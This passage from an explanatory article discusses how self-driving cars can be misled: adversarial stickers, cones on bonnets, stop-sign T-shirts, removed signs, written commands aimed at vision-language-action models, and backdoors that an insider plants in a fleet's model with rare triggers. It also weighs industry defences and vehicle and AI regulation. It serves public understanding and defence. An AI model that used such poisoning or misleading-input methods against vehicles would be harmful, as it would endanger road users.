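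The Tesla cases also weaken the argument that a supervising driver makes such attacks harmless. Tesla made that argument in 2019 after researchers used stickers to steer one of its cars into the oncoming lane. The FSD crashes all happened even though a driver was responsible for supervising the car. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a California motorway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that the system was active.

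### Cones, T-shirts and missing signs

People have deliberately interfered with driverless cars, though by much simpler means than adversarial images. In 2023 activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, and the cars stayed still until someone removed the cone. People have also filmed Waymo cars stopping for a person in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it.

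The cone exploits a car's caution, and the T-shirt exploits the same difficulty with context that the stop sign in the hamburger advertisement exposed. Neither trick requires knowledge of the car's software, yet both changed how the whole car behaved, which many optimised patterns have never done.

Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, was among those who argued that removing a stop sign is much easier than designing an adversarial pattern for it. The tests on production cars strengthen his case, since most of the printed patterns failed, whereas no car's camera can read a missing sign. The argument also applies to appearing attacks, because a person who wants a car to stop can hold up a real stop sign.

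Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car will still detect crossing traffic and brake. That should often be true, but the six red-light crashes show that it isn't always true, at least for Teslas on FSD.

#### What a wrench can't do

The usual reply to Frosst is that an altered sign attracts less attention than a missing one. It is also more selective, because a pattern that works on only one make of car mostly endangers the people in and around those cars, while a missing sign endangers everyone who uses the junction.

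Deniability may matter more. After a crash at a junction with a missing sign, the police would look for whoever took it. If the sign is still there with some graffiti on it, the crash looks like another software error, and the public record already contains many of those. Deniability would suit someone who wanted to hurt a particular person or damage a company without being caught, but it would be useless to the activists with the cones, who wanted attention. Known interference so far looks more like the activists' kind, but any record would undercount interference designed to pass as a software error.

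Scale is a stronger reply in principle, because a thief has to remove signs one at a time, while an attacker can share a working pattern as a file for anyone to print, although someone still has to put up each copy. Patterns often transfer poorly between models, but they should transfer very well between cars that run the same software.

A backdoor would reach more cars than physical tampering, because the attacker corrupts the model once and every car that receives it has the same hidden rule. The accidental fault behind the school-bus recall spread this way, when a single release put it into all 3,067 systems. But central updates also let Waymo install its first fix across the fleet in 12 days. Waymo found the fault quickly because school buses are common. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. A backdoor with a rare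 trigger could remain in the cars for much longer.

Frosst's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that vandals will turn to adversarial stickers, but it applies poorly to an insider who wants a hidden weakness across a fleet. The insider would, however, need access to the training and probably a way to place triggers on the road afterwards.

#### How the industry answers

Companies point out that a car does not depend on one model. Mobileye told Ismail that written commands like CHAI's would be a concern only if a single vision-language-action model controlled the whole car. In its own design, one component proposes a path, a second checks it and a third supplies an alternative. Mobileye gives the example of a braking decision made by majority vote between camera, radar and lidar.

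That vote should help against a projected pedestrian, but it helps less with signs because radar and lidar can't read them. Mobileye's crowdsourced map is more relevant there. The system gives less weight to a sign that is new and that other drivers have not obeyed. This could keep a car from stopping for a stop sign on a T-shirt or one disguised as an advertisement. It could also lead a car to discount a genuine temporary sign, particularly if the first few drivers to pass it were careless.

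A source at another self-driving company told Ismail that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. Attacks like CHAI were therefore mostly a future problem as of February 2026.

### What the rules ask of makers

Vehicle rules cover hacking and crashes in more detail than misleading images. UN Regulation 155, which the EU and many other countries apply but the United States does not, requires a carmaker to have a certified cybersecurity management system before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The carmaker must assess threats, monitor attacks on its vehicles and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A projected pedestrian might count as something similar, but the magnet example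 involves tampering with the car itself, while a patterned sign misleads the car from outside.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers how developers specify, collect and check training data, and what evidence they need to argue that a system is safe. Following it should help developers catch accidental label errors. The specification deals mainly with errors that arise without an attacker. Carmakers generally handle deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

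The US crash-reporting order, last amended in 2025, applies if an automated system was on shortly before the crash. It does not require companies to test whether an adversarial image or a backdoor played a part. NHTSA can demand more information once it opens an investigation, as it has done with Tesla, but it needs a reason to ask about an attack.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses these attacks most explicitly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone those duties matters less for cars. The Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules, so the wording on poisoning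 and adversarial inputs binds carmakers only if those rules adopt it.
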